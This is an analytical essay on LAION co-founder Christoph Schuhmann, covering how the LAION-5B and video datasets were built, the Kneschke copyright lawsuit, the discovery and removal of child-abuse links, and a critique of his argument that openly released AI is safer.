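# Christoph Schuhmann's campaign for open datasets and a public "CERN for AI"

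## Schuhmann, LAION and how the open datasets are made

Christoph Schuhmann is a German schoolteacher and a co-founder of LAION, the Large-scale Artificial Intelligence Open Network, a non-profit association that releases AI datasets and models for anyone to download. Its best-known release, LAION-5B, is a 2022 index of 5.85 billion web links to images, each with a caption. Developers used parts of it to train the image generator Stable Diffusion. In 2023 LAION petitioned for a publicly funded computing facility, a "CERN for AI" named after the European particle physics laboratory. That year it also sent the European Parliament two open letters on the AI Act, the EU's 2024 regulation on artificial intelligence. The petition and letters are collective texts, while Schuhmann gives his own views in interviews and talks.

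Schuhmann teaches physics and computer science, lives on the edge of Hamburg, trained as an actor and takes no pay from LAION. In a 2023 Bloomberg profile carried by Gulf News, he said that LAION grew out of a Discord server for AI enthusiasts in 2021, just after OpenAI had presented DALL-E, a model that generates pictures from written descriptions. DALL-E both impressed and worried him. He said the effects on society would be very bad if the technology ended up "centralized to one, two or three companies". He and others on the server decided to build a training dataset that nobody could restrict.

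LAION started with data because companies were withholding theirs. OpenAI had trained CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a text, on 400 million image-text pairs. It published the trained model but not the pairs. Such a model has open weights, meaning that anyone can download the numbers that make it up, whether or not the training data and code are public. LAION uses "open-source AI" to mean that the training data, the code and the trained model are all public. The difference matters most for foundation models, the large models that a developer trains on broad data and that others then adapt to many tasks. Someone with only the weights can use such a model but cannot rebuild it or look up what it learned from. In *LAION-5B*, Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues (2022) argued that secrecy about training data had concentrated research on image-text models in a few industrial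 laboratories.

### From web page to index entry

The raw material comes from Common Crawl, a non-profit that has crawled the web since 2008 and publishes a snapshot about once a month. At the time of LAION-5B, a snapshot covered around 3 billion pages. Schuhmann and colleagues extracted every image tag with alt-text from the metadata files that accompany each snapshot. Alt-text is the text a web author writes for browsers to show when an image can't be displayed and for screen readers to read aloud to blind visitors. Because these captions were already on the web, LAION could collect billions of them without paying anyone to write them. A language detector then sorted the captions into English, other languages, and text with no detected language.

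So far the team had only links. To check captions against pictures, they had to download the pictures, a step that later led to a lawsuit against LAION. About 300 small cloud machines, each with one gigabyte of memory, processed the links in batches of 10,000, each taking ten to fifteen minutes. At that rate, the machines could process roughly 290 to 430 million links a day, so 50 billion candidates would take four to six months of nonstop work. A program discarded captions of fewer than five characters, image files under five kilobytes, and files that looked malicious, oversized or redundant.

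Then came CLIP. The model turns an image into a list of numbers, a vector $\mathbf{u}$, and a text into another vector $\mathbf{v}$ of the same length. The score is the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\text{similarity} = \frac{\mathbf{u}\cdot\mathbf{v}}{\|\mathbf{u}\|\,\|\mathbf{v}\|}$$

An image and its caption score 1 if their CLIP vectors point the same way and 0 if the vectors are at right angles. Schuhmann and colleagues dropped English pairs that scored below 0.28 and all other pairs below 0.26, using a multilingual version of CLIP for the non-English captions. The score measures similarity between vectors, so 0.28 does not mean that a caption is 28% correct. The filter removed around 90% of the 50 billion candidates.

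One pair that passed has the caption "sun snow dog". It was the top result when the team searched the finished dataset for a dog rolling in the snow at sunset. The pair must have scored at least 0.28 if the detector classified the caption as English, or at least 0.26 if it did not. If the page's owner had instead labelled the same photograph "cheap winter boots free shipping", the pair would still have passed all the earlier checks, because that caption is long enough and in plain English. But the caption's vector would be close to those for shoes and shopping, while the image's vector would be close to those for a dog in snow. If the pair scored 0.12, for example, the filter would drop it, and neither the link nor the caption would reach the index.

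For each surviving pair, LAION published an identifier, the link, the caption, the image's height and width, the CLIP score, and two scores that estimate whether the image is pornographic and whether it has a watermark. The dataset does not include the images themselves, so anyone who wants to train on them has to download them from the links.

The 5.85 billion entries fall into three language groups:

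- 2.32 billion pairs have English captions.
- 2.26 billion have captions in more than a hundred other languages, with Russian (10.6%), French (7.4%), German and Spanish (6.6% each) and Chinese (6.3%) in front.
- 1.27 billion have captions in no detectable language, often the names of products or places.

The filter checks only whether the caption matches the image, so a violent photograph with an accurate caption passes. Schuhmann and colleagues used CLIP to screen for illegal content, but they tagged offensive images instead of deleting them and let users decide whether to remove them. They tagged about 3% of images as sexual content. Schuhmann told Bloomberg that LAION had kept violent images on purpose, because they would help people build software that detects violence. The screening missed some illegal content, and researchers later found links to child sexual abuse material (CSAM) in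 LAION-5B.

The method also depends, awkwardly, on the closed dataset that LAION set out to replace. LAION chose which pairs to include using OpenAI's CLIP, which was trained on that dataset. Schuhmann and colleagues acknowledge that using CLIP was convenient but meant taking on its flaws and biases. They used a small version of the model because OpenAI had not yet released the larger ones when they began, and they expected it to let through some poor matches and reject some good ones.

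### Growth, money and users

The group had 3 million pairs within a few weeks and about 400 million after three months. *LAION-BVD* (Hochlehnert, Nezhurina and colleagues, 2026), a later LAION paper on video, gives the size of that early release, LAION-400M, as 413 million pairs. LAION-5B was fourteen times larger. Members of the Discord server did much of the work, crawling links and running CLIP on their own computers.

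LAION's funding came in small amounts. Gulf News reports that the machine-learning company Hugging Face made a single donation in 2021, while Schuhmann and colleagues thank both Hugging Face and Stability AI for "continuous financial support" and for hosting. Stability AI's founder, the former hedge fund manager Emad Mostaque, had joined the Discord chat and offered to pay for computing without conditions. The volunteers took him for a crank, but about four weeks later they had the use of cloud GPUs (the chips that train and run AI models) that would normally have cost $9,000 or $10,000. Stability AI later used LAION's data to build Stable Diffusion and hired two of LAION's researchers. Schuhmann says he has turned down job offers to keep the association independent.

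Schuhmann put the budget for gathering the data at perhaps $10,000, but using the data costs far more. To test the dataset, the team trained their own CLIP models using 128 to 400 high-end Nvidia chips at a time on JUWELS Booster, a public supercomputer at Jülich in western Germany. On ImageNet, a standard test in which a model names the object in a photograph, their small model trained on LAION-400M got 62.9% right, against 63.3% for OpenAI's original. Their large model got 72.8% against 75.6%, rising to 75.2% when trained on the English part of LAION-5B. Volunteers with rented machines had more or less reproduced the value of a private dataset, but they needed a state-funded supercomputer to show it. The 2023 petition was a request for more computing of that kind.

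Stable Diffusion's developers trained it on the English subset and on two selections LAION had made from the full dataset: 170 million high-resolution images, and 120 million that a simple model had rated as attractive. Google has acknowledged using LAION data for two image generators, Parti and Imagen, the latter of which used the older LAION-400M. According to Gulf News, Google held Imagen back from release because of biases in its output. Schuhmann believes other large companies use the data without saying so. He may well be right, but anyone can download the files, and doing so leaves no record that would settle the question.

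Releasing LAION-5B openly also undercut LAION's own advice on how to use it. In their paper on the dataset, Schuhmann and his colleagues recommended it only for academic research and warned against deploying models trained on it without careful checks. Stability AI, which they thank in the paper for money, had by then built a public product on it.

### The datasets of 2025 and 2026

LAION's later projects move away from captioned pictures. *Project Alexandria* (2025) proposes freeing scientific knowledge from copyright by having language models extract the facts from protected texts. The proposal relies on the principle that copyright protects an author's wording but not the facts. The newest post on LAION's blog announces LAION-Audio-XL, a collection of sound recordings with text, and CLAP2, a family of five models that match sounds to descriptions much as CLIP matches pictures.

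The Big Video Dataset (LAION-BVD) of August 2026 is the largest of the recent releases. As with LAION-5B, the process began with links from Common Crawl. Hochlehnert and colleagues, including Schuhmann, extracted 4.7 billion candidate video links and kept the 1.3 billion that pointed to YouTube, Vimeo or Dailymotion. They tried to download 130 million of these videos and got about 80 million, nearly all from YouTube. They then cut clips and still frames from random samples and had small AI models write the captions ("Describe the video in 20 words or less").

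| Part of the dataset | What it holds | Size | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| BVD-URLs | Links to videos | 1.3 billion | Published on Hugging Face |
| BVD-RAW | Downloaded videos | 80 million (13.5 million hours) | Research institutions that accept LAION's terms |
| BVD-V-55M | Captioned video clips | 55 million (168,000 hours) | Published on Hugging Face |
| BVD-A-10M | Captioned audio clips | 10 million (27,500 hours) | Published on Hugging Face |
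| BVD-I-300M | Captioned still frames | 300 million | Published on Hugging Face |

LAION has published conflicting figures for the total length of the 80 million downloaded videos. The blog gives 13 million hours and the paper gives 13.5 million, but the project page, *LAION Big Video Dataset*, gives 10 million. The lower figure is probably left over from an earlier draft, because the project page also cites the paper under a "10-Million-Hour" title that the current version no longer has. Hochlehnert and colleagues report a mean length of 10.1 minutes, and 80 million videos of that length come to about 13.5 million hours.

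Even the lower figure would far exceed the about 760,000 hours in InternVid, previously the largest open video-text dataset. The team also tested quality. With equal computing, a video model trained on 10 million of their clips beat one trained on 10 million carefully filtered InternVid clips by an average of 2.1 percentage points across several benchmarks.

Since LAION-5B, LAION has begun distributing files as well as links. To collect the data, the team ran 2,000 virtual servers and sent their requests through a residential proxy network, which makes traffic appear to come from household internet connections. The team describes the platforms it collected from as able to restrict or gate access. It added no safety filter during collection, reasoning that the platforms already moderate their content. LAION limits the dataset to non-commercial research and asks users to respect creators' copyright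 and the platforms' terms. The platforms seem unlikely to regard the use of proxies as consistent with that request.

LAION used to rely on home computers and a five-figure budget, but now has research grants from the German government and the EU and time on public supercomputers in Jülich and Italy.

### Kneschke v. LAION

In April 2023 the stock photographer Robert Kneschke found "heaps" of his pictures in a LAION dataset and asked for their removal. LAION answered that it held no copies and kept only a database of links, according to PetaPixel's *Court Rules Against Photographer Who Sued AI Dataset for Copyright Theft* (2024). This accurately described the published index, but LAION did not mention that it had first downloaded the images, which became the subject of Kneschke's lawsuit.

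Germany's Federal Court of Justice set out the facts in a press release, which the picture-industry association CEPIC reproduced in English in *German Federal Court to Hear Landmark AI Training Copyright Case* (2026). In the second half of 2021, LAION downloaded a preview of one of Kneschke's photographs from a stock agency's website and used software to compare the image with its caption. The agency's site prohibited access by "automated programs, applets, bots or the like". Kneschke wants an injunction against the copying.

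LAION's defence is the text and data mining exception, a rule in EU copyright law that allows people to copy works for automated analysis under certain conditions. German law has two versions. Section 44b of the Copyright Act applies to anyone, including companies, but rightholders can opt out. For works on the web, the opt-out is valid only if it is machine-readable. Section 60d applies to research organisations that pursue non-commercial purposes, and rightholders cannot opt out of it.

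The Hamburg Regional Court dismissed the claim on 27 September 2024. It relied on the research rule in section 60d and did not have to decide about section 44b, as the law firm Bird & Bird explains in *Long awaited German judgment by the District Court of Hamburg*. On 10 December 2025 the city's higher court, the Hanseatisches Oberlandesgericht, rejected Kneschke's appeal. It held in *KI und Urheberrecht* (2025) that LAION could rely on both sections. The agency's ban counted as Kneschke's own reservation, but it was not in the machine-readable form that the law requires. On section 60d, the judges treated making a dataset as applied research, since it is a methodical and verifiable step towards later knowledge. Commercial firms could use the dataset too, but that did not change the outcome, because no private company had a decisive influence over LAION. This last finding mattered because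 Stability AI had supported LAION.

According to CEPIC, the court found that Kneschke had not shown that software in the second half of 2021 could read a ban written in ordinary prose. Language models now read terms of service without difficulty, so a court might judge the opt-out differently for a more recent download. The Hamburg judgments also concern a copy that LAION made to check a caption, so they do not settle whether an association may pass 80 million video files to other institutions.

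The Federal Court of Justice heard the case, I ZR 281/25, on 3 September 2026. The presiding judge, Thomas Koch, confirmed that the download was a reproduction, which left only the question of whether an exception justified it. He also said that any later use of the dataset for AI training was irrelevant, according to an AFP report in Unternehmen-Heute's *Datensatz für KI-Training*. Kneschke's lawyer argued that comparing a single picture with a single caption is not data mining, since mining means evaluating large quantities. LAION's lawyer called it a textbook example of data mining, because the comparison produces information about whether the two match. Kneschke's argument seems weaker, because LAION made that comparison billions of times and section 44b expressly covers the analysis of "one or more" works.

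The court gave no ruling that day. Koch explained that it must refer open questions about the underlying EU directive to the Court of Justice in Luxembourg. A week later, *Laion case could steer EU AI copyright reform* (Preiss, 2026) described the judges as poised to do so. Zeitgeistish, a small outlet, has since given 17 December 2026 as the date of the decision in *Fotos für KI-Training* (2026). Neither the court nor a major news organisation has confirmed the date, and the decision that day could be a referral, with a final judgment much later.

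The Luxembourg court already has a related case before it, between a Hungarian press publisher and Google. Szpunar (2026), in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, examined whether the mining exception covers training language models, though he considered the question hypothetical on the facts of that case. His opinion does not bind the judges, and an answer about training would not settle Kneschke's claim, which concerns what LAION did before any model was trained.

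### The objection about consent

Schuhmann's position is broader than the legal defence. The Bloomberg reporter paraphrases him as regarding anything freely available online as fair game. In the same article, Abeba Birhane, a Mozilla Foundation researcher who has studied LAION's data, objected to "a sense of entitlement that whatever is on the Web" is there to crawl. She said the field has made a tradition of assuming that it doesn't need to ask people, or even tell them.

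A victory for LAION in Karlsruhe or Luxembourg would not answer her. The mining exception balances the interests of those who copy against those of copyright holders, and the person in a photograph is usually not the copyright holder. A stock agency can put a machine-readable ban on its site, but someone whose picture a relative posted on a family blog in 2009 has no such tool and probably doesn't know the question arises. Schuhmann's best reply is that an open index at least lets people look, as Kneschke did, whereas nobody outside OpenAI knows what went into DALL-E 2. That is an advantage, but it helps only those who think to search, and only once their pictures are already in the index. LAION offers a form for requesting removal, but by 2023 people had already downloaded the dataset thousands of times, and deleting a link from LAION's copy does not delete it from theirs.

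## The argument that openness makes AI safer

Schuhmann's reply to Birhane, that people can at least look inside an open dataset, belongs to a larger argument: he thinks open AI is safer AI. O'Brien and Hadero (2023), in *Study shows AI image-generators are being trained on explicit photos of children*, quote him as saying that AI will be "much safer and much more fair if we can democratize it". His interviews and slides, read together with the texts that LAION signed, contain four premises:

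1. Powerful models will come whatever governments do, so a pause only hides the work.
2. Control of AI by a few companies or states is a greater danger than wide access to it.
3. Most people mean no harm and will defend against the few who do.
4. Public scrutiny finds and fixes faults sooner than a company's own staff can.

A reader could accept that monopoly is dangerous and still doubt that well-meaning users will stop an attacker in time, so the two premises need to be tested separately.

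### Would a pause only hide the work?

In March 2023 the signatories of an open letter asked AI laboratories to pause the development of large models. LAION published its petition on 29 March, and Hahn, in *Open-source AI*, presented it as a counterpoint to the letter, since LAION wanted faster research on a shared public computer. A month later, Schuhmann told Smith (2023), in *‘Combat godlike AI with benevolent godlike AI’*, that slowing AI by law is "a lost battle because models will get more powerful anyway". He thought such a law would be hard to enforce, and he expected companies like OpenAI to continue their research even if they could not release the results.

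LAION published the petition in two wordings. The signing page, openPetition's *Securing Our Digital Future* (2023), called a slowdown "misguided" and warned that it "might be detrimental" to both safety and progress. The version on LAION's blog, *Petition for Keeping Up the Progress Tempo on AI Research* (Schuhmann, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023), called the same proposal "understandable but untenable". The blog version is politer but makes stronger claims. It said that a slowdown now "will be detrimental" and that companies and states "will make advancements in the dark", while the signing page said only that they could. LAION gave no evidence for the change from "might" to "will".

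The petition's request also fits poorly with its premise. LAION asked for 100,000 accelerators to train models like GPT-4. An installation of that size is hard to hide because it needs a building, a great deal of electricity and a chip supplier who knows where the chips went. A pause would probably miss a small team working on better algorithms in secret, but the largest training runs are about the most visible part of AI development.

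By late 2026 there had been a small but real slowdown. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, agreed with Schuhmann in rejecting a full stop, calling a pause in AI "both infeasible and undesirable". But he also announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model, the long first stage of training, by at least six weeks. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as saying that Anthropic wanted more time to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches what its developers intend. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that no security incident had forced the decision and that the announcement came less than two weeks after Anthropic's stock market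 debut. So a company can slow down publicly, even when this puts it at a disadvantage.

The evidence on what the delay achieved is more favourable to Schuhmann. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports modelling by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, which estimates that dangerous capabilities were delayed by a median of two to three days. Lifland thinks this is slightly too low. Anthropic's 42-day delay therefore postpones those capabilities by only 5 to 7% of its length, because the company's other research continues in the meantime. Anthropic is also experimenting with a measure that would have a greater effect, a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model to improve later ones. If that wait applied throughout the coming acceleration, Lifland expects it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks, while the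 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants in law would delay it by about two months.

Lifland still wants an immediate pause followed by negotiations with China, because he thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of the companies described a similar obstacle, stating that each company is under intense pressure not to slow down alone and that the world lacks the tools for a joint slowdown. They asked the US government to support building those tools. The evidence supports Schuhmann's view of companies acting alone, but there is little evidence about a joint slowdown with inspections, which nobody has tried.

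In September, Amodei (2026) called for slower progress in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Gold (2026) replied the same day in *An open letter to Dario*, proposing a law that would require companies to publish the weights of any model they offer to the public. Gold thinks this would slow the race, presumably because a company that gives away each model earns less to pay for the next. LAION had wanted openness for the opposite reason, to keep progress fast. Gold's law would exempt models that companies keep for internal use, which is where Schuhmann expected the hidden work to happen.

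### Who should hold the superpowers?

In *AI as a Superpower* (2023), an interview with devmio, a platform for software developers, Schuhmann takes the claim that AI should be open source and replaces "AI" with "superpowers". He asks the reader to imagine that only OpenAI, Microsoft, Google, perhaps the Chinese and American governments and five other companies had superpowers. He says people can debate whether governments want the best for their citizens, but Microsoft may just want to sell its products. He adds that such companies could cut a user off at any time, or refuse a request because it competed with something they sell.

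Schuhmann reverses the exercise in the slides for a talk, *Democratizing AI through community organizing*. He defines intelligence as the ability to solve problems and asks the audience to imagine a future in which large companies and nation states control most of that ability. He has them repeat the sentence quietly to themselves, then puts "AI" back into it.

Schuhmann's substitution makes dependence feel real, but its persuasiveness depends mostly on the term he chose to replace "AI". Solving problems can mean finding a tumour in a scan or breaking into a hospital's computers. Replacing "AI" with "skill at designing pathogens" would be no less fair, and it makes open access sound reckless. Schuhmann partly concedes this in the interview, where he says that someone with a very dark view of people would want the state to control superpowers.

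Open release also shifts less power than the analogy implies. Copying weights costs almost nothing, but running a large model for many people takes a data centre, and the companies on his list own the data centres. Training is also expensive, at more than $100 million for GPT-4 according to his slides. Some of the power that does shift goes to states as well as citizens. Amodei's reason for not stopping is that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, but those states can download a model's weights the day a company publishes them.

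Schuhmann could answer that the catastrophe is speculative, while the concentration already exists. He told Smith he worried less about an AI "breaking out" than about disruption at work and the inequality that follows if big companies dominate. He also warned Gulf News that if governments over-regulate, "only a few big corporate players" may be able to afford the formal requirements. This ranking was reasonable for the models of early 2023. It becomes harder to defend as models improve, and Schuhmann himself thought AI might be steering humanoid robots within a decade.

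### Magic wands, viruses and a cure for cancer

The safety of wide access then depends on how people use it. Schuhmann thinks most people are "relatively nice". He told devmio that they are "no angels" but want to live their lives and not destroy anything, and that if everyone had superpowers, everyone could act against the destructive few. When Smith asked whether this was like fighting gun violence with more guns, Schuhmann rejected the comparison, saying that people design weapons to cause damage, whereas an AI model is "more like a magic wand" that most owners would use well. In the 1990s, he said, people feared that computer viruses would overrun the internet, but this did not happen because most users have an interest in keeping it safe.

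Suppose he is right about people. It may still not be enough, because the outcome also depends on how much harm one attacker can do and how reliably others can prevent it. Take a million users, of whom 100 try to cause a disaster, and suppose that defenders stop each attempt with 99% probability. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is

$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 63\%$$

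If restricted access cut the number of attackers to ten, the chance would fall to about 10%. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate the argument's weakness. Even if the other 999,900 users are as nice as Schuhmann believes, they help only to the extent that they raise that 99%.

Computer viruses are easier to defend against than new pathogens. A security company can write one fix and send it to every customer overnight, and most users have to do little more than accept the update. A ruined computer can usually be restored from a backup. Nobody can patch human bodies overnight when someone releases a new pathogen, and a vaccine takes months to make and distribute.

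Defenders will have AI as well. Amodei agrees that the same systems are likely to be among the best tools against AI that others build carelessly or use maliciously. Schuhmann's best argument on this point is probably that releasing weaker image generators early gives people time to learn to distrust photographs and researchers time to learn to detect fakes. If a few laboratories instead perfected the technology in private and it then leaked, society would be unprepared. This argument works as long as the early versions are weak enough that society can survive the harm they do.

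He ended his interview with Smith on a dilemma. Suppose an AI could cure cancer within five years, but releasing it carried "like a 0.001% chance of causing a disaster". How should anyone weigh the two? If only lives count, let $B$ be the lives that release would save, $p$ the probability of disaster and $L$ the lives a disaster would cost. Release has the better expected result when

$$B > p \times L$$

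Cancer kills about ten million people a year. If release brings the cure five years sooner, $B$ is about 50 million.

| Deaths if the disaster happens | Expected deaths at 0.001% | Expected deaths at 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 100 | 100,000 |
| 8 billion (everyone alive) | 80,000 | 80 million |
| 10 trillion (counting future people who would never be born) | 100 million | 100 billion |

At Schuhmann's odds, releasing the AI is clearly better than holding it back, even if the disaster would kill everyone alive. Holding it back is better only if one also counts a vast number of future people. But for a disaster that kills everyone alive, holding the AI back becomes the better choice once the probability exceeds about 0.6%. The example therefore depends heavily on a tiny probability that Schuhmann picked for illustration. A commenter on openPetition objected that half of machine-learning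 researchers see at least a 10% chance of existential catastrophe from AI.

The dilemma also treats using the AI and releasing its weights as one decision. A company could run the AI itself, find the cure and publish it without releasing the weights. The benefit of opening the model is then only what it adds beyond that, which may be far less than 50 million lives. Schuhmann said that he could not settle the question alone and that "there has to be a democratic process". That is a good answer, but it is hard to reconcile with releasing weights, because a later vote cannot undo the release.

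### Is a model like Linux?

In September 2023 LAION told the European Parliament that open-source models are "inherently safer than closed-source counterparts". Its *Recommendations to the EU Parliament regarding the EU AI Act* argues that a larger community can detect and fix more vulnerabilities, as it does for the Linux operating system. Supporters included the AI researchers Yann LeCun and Jürgen Schmidhuber. Mozilla's *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness* made a more careful case, presenting openness as a way to enable independent research and help regulators monitor large systems.

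When someone finds a security hole in Linux, they can point to the faulty lines of code. A maintainer writes a patch, others check it, and the owners of the affected machines install it because they want to be safe. A trained model has no such lines to point to because its behaviour comes from billions of numbers, and researchers mostly have to test it to find out whether it will produce something harmful. The developer can retrain it, but the result is a new model that nobody has to switch to. The people who want the harmful behaviour are the most likely to keep the old version, whereas Linux users rarely have a reason to keep a security hole in their own computers.

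A company that runs a model on its own servers can at least block certain requests and check the output. David Thiel, then chief technologist of the Stanford Internet Observatory, told Hendrix (2023) in *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data* that such a model is easier to patch than one whose makers have released the weights publicly.

LAION's definition of open-source AI also covers the training data, and LAION (2024) complained that the makers of Llama, Mistral and Gemma do not release theirs. The Linux comparison fits data best, because someone who finds a bad entry in a dataset can point to it and delete it. LAION-5B is therefore about as favourable a test of the premise as LAION could have.

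### What scrutiny found in LAION-5B

In April 2023 Schuhmann told Gulf News that he had consulted lawyers and run an automated tool to filter out illegal content. He said he was unaware of any child nudity in the dataset, admitted that he had not reviewed the data in depth, and promised to remove such links at once if anyone notified him. Others in LAION had been less sure. According to 404 Media's *Massive AI Dataset Back Online After Being Cleaned of Child Sexual Abuse*, someone on LAION's Discord server had warned about illegal images that "there's no guarantee all of them are out".

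Outside researchers examined the datasets and found, among other things, that the rate of hateful text in captions was nearly 12% higher in a two-billion-pair part of LAION-5B than in the smaller LAION-400M. Filters that checked only the images left traces of this text behind.

The dataset is too large for anyone to look through in full. Knowing Machines' *Models All the Way* calculates that viewing each image for one second, eight hours a day and five days a week, would take one person 781 years. The law also bars ordinary people from searching for CSAM. Thiel told Hendrix that people in the field had exchanged anecdotes about bad material, but nobody had measured it. An outside party brought the problem to his group after failing to get anyone else to act.

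The method in Thiel (2023), in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, avoided viewing the images. As he explained it to Hendrix, the work began in about September 2023 and went as follows:

1. The team picked entries that LAION's own classifier had scored as most likely to be explicit, or that had suspicious keywords.
2. They sent the links to PhotoDNA, a Microsoft service that recognises known abuse images even after small changes.
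3. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection checked the matches, to weed out false alarms.
4. Using the CLIP vectors of confirmed images, the team found the entries closest to them in meaning. This gave hundreds of thousands of new candidates for PhotoDNA.
5. A classifier from the child-safety organisation Thorn looked for images not yet on any list, and the Canadian centre checked the top results.
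6. Finally, the team compared exact digital fingerprints in the dataset with a list held by the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children.

Press figures differ because some outlets counted suspected images and others counted confirmed ones. The report lists 3,226 suspected instances, and outside parties validated 1,008 of them, according to 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse*. The team examined more than 32 million entries, about half a percent of the dataset, and called the result "a significant undercount", according to The Register's *Study uncovers presence of CSAM in popular AI training dataset* (2023). About 30% of the links they checked were already dead. Thiel's gut feeling was that the true number was two to five times what they found.

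LAION (2023) withdrew its datasets on 19 December, the day before the findings were published. It later complained that it had learned of the findings from a Bloomberg journalist, although researchers normally warn an organisation privately before publishing a security flaw. The complaint is fair, since an earlier warning would have let LAION take the links down sooner.

### The repair

LAION re-released the dataset on 30 August 2024 as Re-LAION-5B, with about 5.5 billion image-text pairs. It had compared fingerprints of its images and links with 16.2 million from the Canadian centre and Britain's Internet Watch Foundation, plus a list from Thiel. It removed 2,236 links, including the 1,008 Stanford had found. Human Rights Watch had reported 399 links to pictures that might expose children's private information, and LAION also removed the matching links.

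An earlier outside study made this possible. LAION had computed the fingerprints in 2023, after Nicholas Carlini and colleagues studied how attackers could insert false images into such datasets. In this case, the open-source process worked much as LAION had described.

Anyone could compare the corrected list with the old one to see which links LAION had removed. If it had removed only the illegal ones, the comparison would have produced a directory of abuse images. LAION therefore also removed tens of millions of other entries, most of them merely likely to be explicit, to hide the illegal links among them.

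LAION is too confident when it calls 2,236 a "strict upper bound" on links to material known to its partners, on the grounds that many of the links are probably dead. It matched exact fingerprints, which change completely if someone resizes or recompresses a picture, so it could have missed altered copies unless they were on Thiel's list. Lists of known images also leave out those that no organisation has yet identified.

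Thiel objected to the release itself. He told O'Brien and Hadero that a scrape of the whole internet "should have been confined to a research operation, if anything", and that nobody should have open-sourced it without much more rigour. He told Hendrix that LAION could have filtered out all the known material while building the dataset if it had consulted a child-safety organisation. Instead, it relied on its own keywords, such as "underaged", which work poorly with an image model. He told Jones (2023), in *A widely used AI image training database contained explicit pictures of children*, that the people behind LAION seemed to be enthusiasts without much experience of safety measures.

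LAION replied in 2024 that an open approach is "the most effective and safe one", because anyone can inspect a dataset and help improve it. Thiel agrees that openness helps people find problems. He told Hendrix that his team could do the analysis only because LAION had been open about the data, and he suspects that closed models have the same problem to varying degrees.

But inspection doesn't require giving the dataset to everyone. Stanford's team needed the index, Microsoft's service and the help of child-protection centres, and LAION could have shared the index with vetted researchers before releasing it to the public. It has since moved partly in that direction by requiring researchers who want Re-LAION-5B to state their affiliation and agree to conditions of use.

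### Copies and models already in circulation

LAION asked everyone with the old dataset to switch to the new one, or to compare the two and delete anything missing from the new one, but it cannot force them to do either.

The models are a bigger problem. Thiel estimated that there were probably thousands based on Stable Diffusion 1.5, many of which users had adapted to make explicit pictures. In the last months of 2023 he knew of at least five cases in which people had apparently used such models to digitally undress schoolchildren or make explicit images of them. Cleaning LAION-5B earlier would not have prevented all of this, because a model trained on adult pornography and ordinary photographs of children can combine the two. The Stanford report does not claim that the abuse images drastically changed what the models could do.

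Runway removed Stable Diffusion 1.5 from Hugging Face on 29 August 2024, the day before LAION announced the clean dataset. The company described this as the planned retirement of unmaintained models. According to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*, the Berkeley researcher David Evan Harris had recently asked Runway why the model was still there. The removal stopped new downloads from that page but did not affect the copies on people's own computers, which Lloyd Richardson of the Canadian centre had said eight months earlier could not be taken back.

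## The proposed public research facility

Because a release is permanent, a public laboratory that trains powerful models needs clear rules about what it releases. In its petition, LAION asked governments to build such a laboratory for open models as powerful as GPT-4, OpenAI's newest at the time. Schuhmann and colleagues described the facility as follows:

- It would have at least 100,000 state-of-the-art accelerators. JUWELS, then Germany's largest scientific supercomputer, had about 4,000, according to Hahn.
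- The EU, the US, the UK, Canada, Australia and "other willing countries" would set it up with public money.
- Experts in machine learning and supercomputing would run it, and democratically elected institutions in the member countries would oversee them.
- It would release its models as open source and give researchers access to the training data, including text, audio, video and program code.
- Smaller companies could adapt the models to their own needs and keep control of the weights and their data.
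- Internationally renowned experts would do high-risk work in safety laboratories with graded security levels, like those of biological laboratories, and would design countermeasures there.

LAION did not explain in the petition how anyone would get time on the machines, but Schuhmann gave his own ideas in interviews. He told Smith that a board of directors should decide quickly which applicants get access, as long as they pass "basic security checks". Politicians and scientists would elect the board "without years of bureaucracy", and its members would represent AI professors, open-source researchers and medium-sized businesses. Before the petition, he had told devmio that anyone should be able to use a public supercomputer if experts reviewed the work and the user released all papers, datasets and model checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights) under a fully open licence. Companies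 could still do sensitive fine-tuning on their own computers and keep the results private.

Most of this board would come from groups that want time on the machine. Schuhmann did not mention a seat for safety specialists or say whether the elected institutions could overrule the board.

### Open release and secure laboratories

The comparison with biological laboratories shows a conflict between the facility's security levels and the plan to release everything. A virologist can publish a paper about a dangerous virus while keeping the virus in a locked freezer, but an AI model's weights are both the research result and the hazard. If the laboratory publishes them, its security levels can no longer contain the model.

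LAION asked for "the results of such safety research" to be public, which could mean releasing the findings but not the model. Schuhmann's licence condition explicitly covers checkpoints. The two positions would be consistent if the secure laboratories were exempt from the rule on open release, but neither LAION nor Schuhmann stated such an exemption.

Suppose the facility trains a general model on scientific papers, and after three months its testers find that the model gives real help with designing pathogens. Nobody classed the project as high-risk at the start, so it ran on the ordinary machines under an open licence. The texts do not specify who could now stop the release, or whether one member country could block it over the others' objections. LAION's only criterion for the secure laboratories is "broad scientific consensus" that a development would predictably do significant harm,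 and researchers rarely reach a consensus that quickly about a new model.

The security checks would not help much either. They apply only to research groups that want computing time, perhaps a few thousand of them, while anyone could download the finished model.

Two weeks after the petition, the digital-policy organisation Open Future welcomed it. Alek Tarkowski argued in its *LAION petitions for a European public AI mission* (2023) that states should build public alternatives to commercial AI as well as regulate it. He thought the plan would democratise AI through both democratic oversight of its development and open access to the technology. He also thought involving elected institutions would ensure responsible use, which seems too optimistic because those institutions would oversee only the facility.

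### One site or several?

Jenia Jitsev, LAION's scientific director and a researcher at the Jülich supercomputing centre, wanted a single large machine. He explained why in Hahn's article *Top researchers on the AI Act*, about LAION's first open letter, which repeated the request for public computing. When thousands of GPUs train a model together, each works on its share of the data and calculates how the model's numbers should change. The GPUs must combine their results before the next step, and a training run has a great many steps.

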